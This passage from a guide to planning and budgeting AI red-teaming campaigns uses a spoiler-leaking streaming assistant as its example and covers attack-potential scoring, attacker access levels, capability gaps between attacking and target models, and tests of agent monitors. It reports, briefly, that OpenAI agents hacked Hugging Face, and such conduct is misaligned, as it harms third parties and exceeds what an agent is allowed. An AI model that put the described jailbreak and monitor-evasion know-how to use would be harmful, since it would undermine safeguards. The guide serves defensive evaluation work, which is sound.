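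The evidence is stronger for precision than for examples and definitions. The researchers varied precision deliberately, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so some other feature of those texts may explain the difference. Together, the four features accounted for only about 6% of the variation in results. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as attacker or target. But no people took part, and a human tester may react to a definition of harm differently from a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

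A planner therefore shouldn't delete the definition of a spoiler to get a higher rate. The judges need it anyway, and NIST gave its red teamers both definitions and examples. The planner would do better to give some testers broad instructions and others precise ones, then compare what they find. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the exact text would help attackers. If a campaign finds few privacy failures, readers can then check whether anyone asked the testers to look for them.

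### Signs of a badly set question

A planner can catch many bad questions by drafting two versions of the report's main conclusion before the campaign, one for if the red team finds a successful attack and one for if it doesn't. If the head of product would do the same thing after reading either version, the test won't inform her decision. If the planner has written in the second version that the assistant "is safe", the question is too broad, because no search could show that.

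Words like "unsafe" and "concerning" in a plan are conclusions, as *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* points out, so two judges who receive only those words may score the same reply differently. A plan that dictates every prompt is too rigid, because it leaves testers no room to find a failure that the planner didn't foresee. The plan should fix the target, the limits and the standard of evidence, and let the testers choose their attacks within those limits.

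An overly broad scope is often the easiest fault to correct in a plan. A small organisation can produce credible evidence if it tests one system, in one setting, for one or two serious risks. If a plan gives two testers a fortnight to look for a dozen kinds of harm, the planner should shorten the list before testing starts.

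## Judging what is technically feasible

Before spending much money, the planner needs to know whether the assumed attacker could carry out the attack, and whether the testers can stand in for that attacker. A fan of the streaming service can't see the rules of the assistant's filter, but a tester with a staff account can, so an attack that works for the tester may not work for the fan. A rival company may put engineers on the problem for months, while the service can afford two testers for a fortnight, so the rival may succeed even if the testers fail.

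### Attack potential

The Japanese guide's optional scale rates attacks by skill, tools and access but leaves out time. Laboratories that certify security products such as smartcards use a more detailed method called *attack potential*. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for the international standard on certifying such products, gives points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

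| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each extra month or part of one, reaching 13 at four months, and 2 more for each month or part beyond that, to a maximum of 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
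| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is what only a few individuals have. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs it for less than a day, "moderate" if for less than a month, and "difficult" if for longer. Specialised equipment includes elaborate attack software that the attacker has to write.

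A total of 0 to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. Evaluators list the possible attacks, score each one on paper, and run tests where the analysis needs confirming. If a manufacturer claims that a product resists attackers at the High level, one successful attack that scores 21 points fails it.

Evaluators can sometimes judge whether an attack is feasible with arithmetic alone. In the manual's worked example, users unlock a terminal with a number of at least four digits. The system forbids repeated digits and runs such as 4567, which leaves 5,026 four-digit numbers. Six wrong guesses lock the terminal for an hour, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock, and will find the number after 2,513 guesses on average, or about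 42 hours. A layman could do this within a week, so the attack scores 1 point. A streaming service that locks accounts after repeated refusals should check when its count of refusals resets.

Evaluators can also rule out an attack that takes too long. If a system changes its key every week and the attack needs two weeks, the attacker has no window of opportunity. Similarly, the streaming service could wait until ten days before broadcast to load the plot of a finale into the assistant. An attack that takes six weeks to develop would then come too late, unless the attacker had practised on earlier series.

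Common Criteria warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. The EU has adjusted them for one kind of hardware in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). Common Criteria (2025) also corrects the 2022 edition, and a planner should check these corrections before writing point values into a contract.

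### The same attack before and after a leak

Suppose a rival company wants the plot of an unaired finale. Its engineers, one of them an expert on language models, take six weeks to find a message that gets past the assistant's filter. They learn how the filter works from a contractor bound by a confidentiality agreement, and they write their own attack software. For three of the six weeks they need live access, through accounts the service's operator might notice and close. Then one of them posts the message on a forum, and a fan copies it.

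| Factor | Rival's engineers | Fan with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 24 (High) | 0 (Basic) |

Both columns are correct, and a plan that records only the first column will badly underestimate the danger from fans. The rules for smartcards avoid this problem by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure devices, elapsed time can add up to 6 points for discovery and up to 10 for use. Separate scores also suit jailbreaks well. One difference is that the streaming service can block a message once it learns of it, while smartcard makers often can't update cards that customers already hold.

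The scores also depend on judgement. If a second evaluator judged the engineer only proficient and found the filter's design in a public document, the rival's total would fall from 24 to 18, and the rating from High to Moderate. It is worth having two people score each attack separately and write down their reasons. They should consider whether the attacker could substitute one resource for another. For example, a capable AI model might replace the expert and shorten the six weeks.

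Three further limits matter for AI systems:

- The basic method has no factor for luck, although the same message to a language model may work on one try in a hundred. The evaluators can estimate how many tries the attacker would need, then count the time and access those tries require.
- Weaknesses can combine. If one attack reveals the assistant's standing instructions, a second attack that depends on knowing them becomes easier, so separate scores can make the system look stronger than it is.
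- The total doesn't include motivation, because it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from how much somebody wants to make it. A score of 0 means that an attack is easy, not that anyone will try it. Nor is the total a price, and estimating an attacker's cost in dollars takes a different method.

### Levels of access

What an attacker can do with a language model depends heavily on access, which has three broad levels.

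At the lowest level of access, the attacker has only the public interface, such as the chat window in the streaming app. She can send messages and read the replies, but the service can limit how many messages she sends, record them and close her account.

At the next level, the attacker also has information such as the assistant's standing instructions or the filter's rules. Former employees and contractors are the obvious examples. With this information, the attacker may be able to tell whether the model or the filter stopped her last attempt, and so waste fewer tries.

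At the highest level, the attacker has the full model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. She can run a private copy with no outside filter, limit on attempts or monitoring. She can also train away much of the model's own resistance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a relatively small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its capabilities intact.

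Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If the streaming service built its assistant on one, the rival's engineers could practise on their own copy and test the live service only at the end. They still wouldn't have the plot notes, or the filter if the service wrote it, so the planner should record the access level for each part of the system.

Testers need at least as much access as the attacker they represent. If they test only through the chat window, finding no failures provides almost no evidence about what an attacker with the model's weights could do. Giving testers more access than the attacker would have can save time, as in OWASP's assumed-breach tests, but a success may then depend on the extra access. Testers can check part of this with little effort by repeating the successful attack from an ordinary account. If it works there, any user who obtains the attack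 message can use it, although the planner still doesn't know how long an outsider would take to find it.

### Matching the team to the attacker

Security specialists who protect AI companies also classify attackers by *operational capability*, from OC1 (least capable) to OC5 (most capable). Gekker and colleagues describe OC3 as persistent non-state groups, OC4 as leading institutions with cyber capabilities, and OC5 as states with very large resources. The scale covers theft and sabotage, such as breaking into a company to copy its model weights, but not writing jailbreaks.

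Commercial red teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, often at high cost, but none can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. An AI company that gets a clean report from a good commercial team has therefore learned little about whether it could withstand an attack by the most capable states. Companies also weaken many exercises by giving the testers too few resources or forbidding the methods a real attacker would use.

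Gekker and colleagues propose specifications that would set a red team's expertise, size, working time, starting access and permissions for each attacker level. The specifications would state amounts, such as person-years of expert work and an operating budget, so that a company couldn't meet them with a token exercise. At OC5, where testers can't match the attacker's skill, the company would compensate by giving the testers what a state might obtain for itself, including an employee's login, entry to the building and full knowledge of the system. Gekker and colleagues also suggest that governments run some of the tests, because governments have intelligence about what such attackers can do.

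These specifications don't exist yet. The experts consulted for the paper ranked the idea second among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could profit from stricter requirements. A planner can still use the basic idea now by adding two columns to the threat model, one for what the attacker has and one for what the testers have.

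| | Rival company | Streaming service's testers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Five engineers, one of them an expert | Two proficient testers |
| Time | Six weeks | Two weeks |
| Knowledge | Filter rules, from a contractor | Filter rules, from the first day |
| Access | Accounts that the service may close | Accounts that stay open |
| Tools | Attack software written for this assistant | Public testing tools |

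In this example, the testers' greater knowledge and access partly make up for their shortage of people and time, but not for their weaker tools. The service can pay for better tools or state in the report that the campaign didn't cover an attacker who writes custom software.

### When a model plays the attacker

Many campaigns use a language model to write the attacks, so the planner must also judge whether that model is good enough. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the safeguards from 22 open models, because a model that still has them typically refuses to help with red teaming. The attacking models then used four automated methods that imitate human persuasion and rewording, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.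 A separate model judged the replies.

The researchers measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. Success fell steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, they calculated logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and defined the capability gap as

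*δ* = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The median curve across most of the targets was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

If the attacker and target have the same score, *δ* is 0 and the curve gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 60% against a target that scores 80% would succeed on about 8% of requests. With the scores reversed, the rate would be about 71%. The target's safeguards might be equally good in all three cases, so a planner who saves money by using a weaker attacker can get a reassuring result that has little to do with the target.

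Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect unusually heavy safety training, since the Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. The curve is therefore only a rough guide to whether an attacking model is suitable, and can't replace testing the particular target.

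The results are also from 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable than any in the study. The general relationship will probably hold for longer than the specific numbers. An unchanged system can become easier to attack when someone releases a stronger open model that attackers can use, so a planner should reconsider any old judgement of "not feasible" after such a release.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, based on treating a human as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because people learn from one success and apply it to the next request, and they can use AI models themselves. The study is better evidence for giving human testers a strong model than for replacing them.

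The study also found that an attacking model's success was more closely related to its scores in social sciences such as psychology than to its scores in science and mathematics. This is a reason not to choose an attacker only for its coding skill, though it doesn't prove that psychological knowledge causes better attacks. A better model for giving the attacker feedback during an attack picked out the most promising message more accurately, but barely changed whether any of the 25 messages succeeded. Spending on a stronger attacker is therefore likely to achieve more than spending on stronger feedback, but the campaign still needs a reliable judge for the final count.

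A planner who uses a commercial model as the attacker should read a sample of its messages before trusting the results. If the attacking model refused to write half of the attacks, the target was never tested against them, but an automated report may still count them as failed attacks.

### When nobody can carry out the attack

Testers cannot safely or legally carry out some attacks. The evaluation's planner can instead ask people only to plan such an attack, and have experts judge whether the plans would work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early exercise of this kind, which the research organisation RAND ran with language models available in summer 2023.

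The main comparison had 12 teams of three researchers and four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two language models. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans alone, then met to discuss them. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained their reasons first, then the expert who gave the highest, and then everyone submitted a final score.

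The researchers combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. This lower score suits an attack in which every part has to work. Points in attack potential are added instead, because they measure the different kinds of effort an attack takes.

Plans made with a language model scored 3.30 on average, and plans made without one scored 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). However, with only 12 teams, the exercise could have missed a real effect. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so they don't rule out that the model helped.

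The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more. Three extra teams, all with access to a language model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score needs discounting, because only four experts assessed the plan and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the team's records that its skill at jailbreaking hadn't produced the high score.

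The finding about the models is now out of date. Brent and McKelvey (2025), also writing for RAND, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models do raise the risk. The study's design is still useful, especially the comparison group. The streaming service could borrow it by asking some fans to find out an ending using the assistant and others using only the internet. If both groups succeed equally often because the script has already leaked, fixing the assistant won't protect the finale. A planner who copies the design should use more teams and spread skills evenly among them, or differences between the testers may hide the effect of the system.

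### Weak stand-ins

A report with no successful attacks can result from either a strong defence or a weak red team. The coding agent in the previous section had an attack success rate of 0.00% and looked secure until someone tried a targeted attack.

Published tests of AI defences often miss attacks that would succeed. In October 2025, researchers retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. They got past most of the 12, although for most of them the original tests had found few or no successful attacks. Those tests had typically relied on attacks that existed before the defence did. A real attacker can study a defence and change tactics, so replaying a fixed list of attacks is a poor way to test it.

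A plan should therefore give testers time to learn how the defence works and to revise their attacks after each failure. It should also require the final report to describe the testers as carefully as it describes the system. The head of product can weigh a finding such as "Two proficient testers with public tools found no leaks in two weeks" against the rival's resources, but she can't do that with "No leaks found" alone.

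### Cheap checks and a pilot

The easiest check is whether the system has the feature an attack depends on. *Securing the AI Agent*, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes an automated tool that does this by first building a profile of what an AI agent can do. If an attack needs a feature that the agent seems to lack, the tool sends at most one light probe and moves on. It begins the remaining attacks with mild requests and tries stronger ones only after a refusal. It also has rules for stopping once it has confirmed a weakness.

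Tencent's tool has to learn about the agent through conversation, and an agent may describe its own features wrongly. A planner who works for the system's owner can ask the engineers instead. At the streaming service, one email could settle several scenarios:

- If the assistant can't read viewers' reviews, nobody can attack it by planting instructions in a review.
- If it has no tool for issuing refunds, nobody can trick it into paying one.
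- If it has no access to the plot of the unaired finale, it can't reveal the ending, though it may guess correctly.

The planner should note the date and version for each answer, because the next update may add the missing feature.

For the scenarios that remain, a small pilot can show whether the testers are capable of the work. The service could invent a series, write an ending for it and put the ending in a test copy of the assistant's database, so that no real secret is at risk. Yang and colleagues use planted markers in a similar way to make success easy to verify. Nobody can have read the invented ending elsewhere, so if the assistant repeats its unusual details, judges have little reason to disagree about whether the attack worked.

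One tester then spends a day trying to extract the ending, first with the filter off and then with it on. This takes little work and distinguishes between several possibilities that a single test could not separate.

| Filter off | Filter on | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending leaks | Ending leaks | The attack is feasible | Repair the assistant before paying for a large campaign |
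| Ending leaks | No leak | The tester can beat the model but hasn't beaten the filter | Spend the main campaign on the filter |
| No leak | No leak | The model is strong, or the tester is weak | Try a stronger tester or a weaker model |
| No leak | Ending leaks | Chance, or a mistake in the set-up | Check the settings and repeat |

Planners are most likely to misread the third row as good news. To find out which explanation is right, the service can remove the instruction to keep endings secret and ask the tester to try again. If the assistant still doesn't reveal the ending, something is wrong with the test, such as a database that the assistant can't read. If it does reveal the ending, the set-up works, and a stronger tester can attack the original version.

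The planner can drop a scenario if the system lacks a feature the attack needs. A one-day pilot that produces no leak is not enough reason to drop it, because an attack that rarely works may need far more tries than a day allows.

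## Weighing what a campaign costs against what it returns

Once the planner knows which attacks are feasible, she has to decide whether testing for them is worth the money. Published cost estimates range from less than a dollar for an automated run to months of staff time, largely because they include different things. The returns are harder to estimate, since much of the benefit comes from preventing harm.

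### What to include in the cost

At the $100 an hour that OpenAI apparently paid its outside experts, the 143 person-days in Ofcom's example would cost about $114,000. A small expert team can cost much less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in March 2026 that one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI by two people, one of them from Redwood Research. At the same hourly rate, the staff time would cost about $12,000 for the first test and $24,000 for the second.

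Those sums exclude the cost of keeping such people available. In six months of 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments for all its work. A team's size also doesn't indicate how much it will spend on computing. Only three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR says AI companies have given it access to models and tokens (the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model). A planner who receives such help should record it at its normal price, or the next campaign will look unexpectedly expensive.

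Most of a campaign's computing costs may come from running models rather than sending messages to them. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model designs automated attackers and keeps the best of each generation. One search over ten generations cost $500 to $1,000. Nearly all of that spending was for three graphics processors over five days, while queries to the commercial model that designed the attackers cost about $10.

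The $500 to $1,000 doesn't include labor, such as checking the automatic judge. Five people each read 200 replies, which at two minutes a reply would take about 33 hours in total. The check was worth doing because the published accuracy figures imply that a majority of the readers rejected 13 of the 151 replies the judge had labeled successes, and found 10 successes among the 49 it had labeled failures.

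Some campaigns also need experts in the subject. The streaming service might pay a scriptwriter to decide which details give a plot away, since a tester who has never seen the series can't tell.

Giving testers access also takes the system owner's time. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Someone has to set up accounts for this kind of access, protect confidential material and answer the testers' questions. Cutting back on this work can spoil the campaign. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time, which makes their results less rigorous and gives readers less reason to trust them.

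The last item is calendar time. If the streaming service delays its launch by three weeks while the testers work, the lost subscriptions are part of the cost.

### The work after the attack

Planners who budget for automated attacks can easily forget the cost of handling the results. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, divides the cost of a campaign into five parts: producing candidate findings, checking them and removing duplicates, establishing how much damage they could do, preparing evidence for a repair, and getting the repair prioritised, reviewed and released. The cost of checking is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the hours each one takes and the checker's hourly cost.

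For example, suppose a tool produces 600 apparent spoilers for $300, or 50 cents each. Checking each one takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, which adds $6,000. If 150 are genuine and distinct, each of those has cost $42, not including repairs.

The same problem affects the boldest recent claim about saving time. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say a tool from their company, Dreadnode, cuts red teaming from weeks to hours. An operator describes the goals in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes up the results. In a test of Meta's Llama Scout model, the agent made 674 attacks in pursuit of 68 goals in about three hours and reported 573 findings, with a success rate of 85%.

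However, the results also list 253 of the 674 attacks as refusals. Only 421 (62%) produced compliance, 401 of them full and 20 partial. The number of remaining findings, 152 of 573, matches the number rated "low" in severity, so the headline rate probably counts some refusals as successes. Someone would have to read the replies to check, which would take about 48 hours for all 573 findings at five minutes each.

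The three hours also cover only a limited set of attacks. Based on their company's own work, Dheekonda and colleagues state that full assessments take days. They didn't compare the agent's choices with those of expert testers. The tool plausibly saves a lot of programming, but that isn't a reason to cut the whole schedule from weeks to hours.

### People or software

Manual red teaming takes skilled people, long preparation and a lot of time. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) adds that human testers can be inconsistent and overlook some kinds of attack. It favours a hybrid approach in which software does the repetitive work under human direction.

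The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a website where people try to break AI systems in a series of challenges. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, sorted 19,823 sessions into manual and automated ones, using simple rules, a trained classifier and language models. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6%. But successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones.

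Neither difference shows what would happen if a planner switched the same testers from one method to the other. People who can write attack software may be better testers anyway. And as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, testers don't bother to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so the quick solutions end up in the manual group. The times are also too inconsistent to use in a budget, because the paper elsewhere gives a median of 22 minutes for everyone who solved a challenge, which is longer than both other medians. Pearce and Landers co-wrote both this paper and the Dreadnode paper, so the two aren't independent evidence for automation.

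The number of attempts is no better a basis for comparison. Automated sessions on Crucible averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that the cost of one attempt differs greatly between people and software, and that the average entrant in an open competition poorly represents a skilled attacker. A planner can avoid both problems by giving each method the same total budget, including the cost of checking its results, and comparing the distinct flaws each finds.

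Some of the clearest prices come from penetration testing, where AI agents attack ordinary computer networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) ran two versions of an agent called ARTEMIS alongside professionals. The versions cost $18.21 and $59 an hour and found similar numbers of vulnerabilities. The agent reported a lesser flaw in one device and moved on, missing a critical one that would have let an attacker run commands. It also reported a failed login as successful. But it found a weakness in an old server that none of the professionals found, because their modern browsers would not load the page.

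In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), AI agents attacked a practice network built to be vulnerable. Agents given software to structure their work cost $72 to $112 per test. The paper estimates that a junior human tester at $150 an hour would cost $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage, but calls the comparison illustrative. Human testers also explain the problems they find and advise on repairs. A network full of deliberate flaws also makes the agents look more effective than they would on an ordinary network.

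Software suits known attacks that need many variations, while people are better for unfamiliar systems and serious findings that need judgement. Mulla and colleagues sensibly suggest that people look for a promising approach first and then use software to try variations on it. For the streaming service, a tester might discover in a morning that the assistant is careless about minor characters, then run a program overnight to test it on all of them.

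### What a campaign returns

A campaign can produce four kinds of return:

- *Flaws found* are distinct weaknesses that a person has confirmed. Twenty messages that exploit the same gap in the filter count as one.
- *Flaws fixed* are those that the developer has repaired and tested again. Until then, a finding has protected nobody.
- *Confidence gained* is the change in how likely the owner thinks a serious flaw is. A campaign can raise or lower that estimate.
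- *Decisions changed* are choices that the owner would have made differently without the campaign, such as delaying a launch or buying another product.

If the red team finds a flaw and the head of product delays the launch until engineers have repaired it, the finding, the repair and the delay all avert the same loss, so the planner should count that loss only once.

### The working formula

For one possible flaw, the input-output ratio is

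*R* = (*p* × *d* × *L*) / *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the flaw exists, *d* is the chance that the campaign finds it if it exists, *L* is the loss averted if somebody fixes it, and *C* is the cost of the campaign. A ratio above 1 means that the expected saving exceeds the cost. If the campaign looks for several flaws, the planner works out *p* × *d* × *L* for each, adds the results and divides once by the total cost.

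The best starting point for *p* is the record of similar systems. If four of the service's last ten assistant releases leaked plot secrets, 40% is a reasonable estimate, but ten releases is a small sample, so a range of 20% to 60% is justified. A new filter or database is a reason to adjust the estimate.

To estimate *d*, the service can plant flaws in a test copy without telling the testers. If they find five out of ten, *d* is about 50%. Engineers tend to plant the kinds of flaws they already understand, so *d* may be lower for unknown flaws.

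*L* is smaller than the damage a flaw could do. Suppose a leaked finale would cost $1 million in lost viewing, there is a 50% chance that somebody would exploit the flaw before the broadcast, and a repair would prevent 60% of the expected damage. The loss averted is then $1 million × 0.5 × 0.6, or $300,000. If the engineers might never make the repair, the planner should also multiply by the chance that they will.

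There may be no past incidents from which to estimate the cost of a severe harm. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A company can do this on a small scale by describing one incident in detail and estimating the cost of each consequence. This method is better at showing how large a loss could be than how likely it is.

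*C* includes everything listed at the start of this section. The expected cost of repairs can be added to *C* or subtracted from *L*, but not both.

### Carrying the ranges through

Single estimates don't show how uncertain the ratio is, so the planner should give each term a range that she is, say, 80% sure contains the right value. The table shows invented figures for the streaming service.

| Term | Unfavourable | Central | Favourable |
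|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flaw exists (*p*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of finding it (*d*) | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Loss averted (*L*) | $100,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Cost (*C*) | $40,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Ratio (*R*) | 0.15 | 2 | 15 |

The central estimate suggests that the campaign would return twice its cost. The extremes differ by a factor of 100, but all four estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction to reach either one. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a multiplying scale, the planner can combine the ranges with

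ln *F* = √[(ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + (ln *f*₃)² + (ln *f*₄)²],

where each *f* is the larger end of a range divided by the smaller end. Here these are 3, 2.3, 9 and 1.6, which gives an *F* of about 14. The 80% range for the ratio therefore runs from about 0.4 to 5.6, around a middle value of 1.5. (The middle is below 2 because the central values of *p* and *d* are closer to the top of their ranges on this scale.)

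The calculation also shows that improving the loss estimate would be more useful than getting a firm quotation from the testers, which would hardly change the range. If the service's accountants could narrow the estimated loss to between $200,000 and $450,000, the range would shrink to about 0.7 to 3.5.

The errors may not be independent. A complicated system is more likely to contain flaws, and its flaws are harder to find, so a planner who underestimates its complexity will set *p* too low and *d* too high. These two errors partly cancel out. Errors would add up if, for instance, an inexperienced planner underestimated both the cost and the testers' chance of missing a flaw.

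### When counting findings misleads

Counting findings per dollar avoids the difficulty of estimating losses, but it ignores how much damage each vulnerability could do. *Collaborative penetration testing suite for emerging generative AI algorithms* (2025) uses this measure for several security methods. It puts the cost per vulnerability at $430 for a method called blockchain logging and $46,000 for red-team simulations, and describes the simulations as less cost-effective. Even if these figures are accurate, that conclusion doesn't follow. A company could find 107 vulnerabilities through logging for the price of one found by red-teaming, but logging is the better value only if those 107 together would do more damage than the one.

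Average cost per finding can mislead even when the flaws are equally serious. In the practice network, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed 27 findings at $2.68 each, while one using the newer Opus 4.8 confirmed 31 at $3.63 each. The newer model found four more flaws for an extra $40, or about $10 each, which any company with a real network would gladly pay, assuming the difference wasn't luck.

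A target for findings per dollar also changes what testers do. If the streaming service paid a fixed fee for each leak, a sensible contractor would collect dozens of easy spoilers about minor characters before spending a day on the finale. Paying by severity helps, as long as the service defines severity before testing starts.

### The value of finding nothing

The formula counts only flaws that somebody finds and fixes. A campaign that finds nothing can also be valuable if it changes a decision.

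Suppose that without a test, the head of product would postpone the launch until after the finale, which would cost $80,000 in lost subscriptions. She thinks there is a 40% chance of a flaw that would cost $300,000 on average if she launched now. The expected loss from launching untested is $120,000, so postponing is cheaper.

Now suppose she can hire testers who would find such a flaw 90% of the time. There is a 64% chance that they find nothing, in which case the chance that a flaw remains is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%, and the expected loss from launching falls to $18,750. She would then launch and be $61,250 better off, on average, than if she had postponed. There is a 36% chance that they find the flaw, in which case she postpones, as she would have without the test, and gains nothing from it. The test is therefore worth 64% of $61,250 to her, or about $39,000.

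Weaker testers would find the flaw only half the time, so a clean result from them would leave a 25% chance of a flaw and an expected loss of $75,000. She would still launch, but the test would be worth only $4,000. If each team charged $30,000, she should hire the first and turn down the second, whose test would cost more than it was worth.

### Rare catastrophes

When a flaw is very unlikely but would do enormous damage, the ratio of expected return to cost depends heavily on the estimated chance that the flaw exists. A $1 million campaign might have a 10% chance of finding such a flaw if it exists, and repairing it might avert a $10 billion loss. If the chance that the flaw exists is one in a hundred, the ratio is 10. At one in a thousand it is 1, and at one in a hundred thousand it is 0.01.

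To tell the last two chances apart from experience, the planner would need records of many thousands of similar systems, which nobody has. Two honest experts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same campaign, and a planner who wants a particular answer can find a respectable number to support it. An honest estimate would be a wide range, but the break-even point is more useful to report, for example, "The campaign pays for itself if the chance of this flaw is above one in a thousand." Managers can then debate whether the chance is above that threshold.

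The ratio also depends on whose losses it includes. If a chatbot helps someone commit fraud, the victim bears most of the loss and the developer may bear very little. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore test too little.

### Whether to set a fixed minimum

These faults are the main argument for requiring some testing whatever the ratio. The formula needs an estimate of *p*, which comes largely from earlier tests. A company that wrongly assumes its system is safe will calculate a low ratio, skip the test and never discover its mistake. A fixed minimum of testing provides evidence about *p* even when the ratio is low. It also makes it harder for a manager to cancel a test by choosing convenient numbers, and it protects outsiders whose losses the company has left out.

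The minimum amount of testing can be cheap when software does it. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 automated penetration tests, recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacking model and target. It estimates that each run costs about as much as a run with an earlier tool, which was 30 to 60 cents, so 30 runs would cost about $9 to $18.

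A fixed minimum can waste money and give false comfort. A company with a hundred harmless internal chatbots might spend $10,000 on each, when the same $1 million would do far more good spent on the one system that can move customers' money. Managers may also treat the minimum as all they need to do. An attack that fails in all 30 independent runs could still succeed nearly 10% of the time (at the 95% confidence level). In the study, one model fully broke into the target in 85% of its runs but never reused a stolen password, so a company that relied on that model could miss attacks that depend on reusing one.

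The reply is convincing if the minimum is the same for every system, but less so if it depends on the harm a system could do. The streaming service could exempt a chatbot that only recommends films, require a short test for one that knows unaired plots, and require a full campaign for one that can issue refunds. It can then use the ratio to decide how much to spend above the minimum.

Such a rule should specify what the test must be able to detect, because a company can spend the required sum on testers who have no useful access. The EU's Code of Practice does not prevent this. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means. A stronger rule would require testers to find at least eight of ten planted flaws before anyone relies on a clean result. If they found only three, the company would have to improve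 the test, even if it had spent the minimum.

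## Measuring what an attack would cost an attacker

An attack success rate doesn't show what each attempt costs. Suppose two attacks can get a spoiler out of the streaming service's assistant. An automated attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, at 2 cents per attempt. The other succeeds half the time, but an expert has to spend a day preparing each attempt, which costs $800. If the attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is

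cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success,

or $2 for the automated attack and $1,600 for the expert's. A report that ranked attacks by success rate would put the expert's first, although far more people could afford the automated one.

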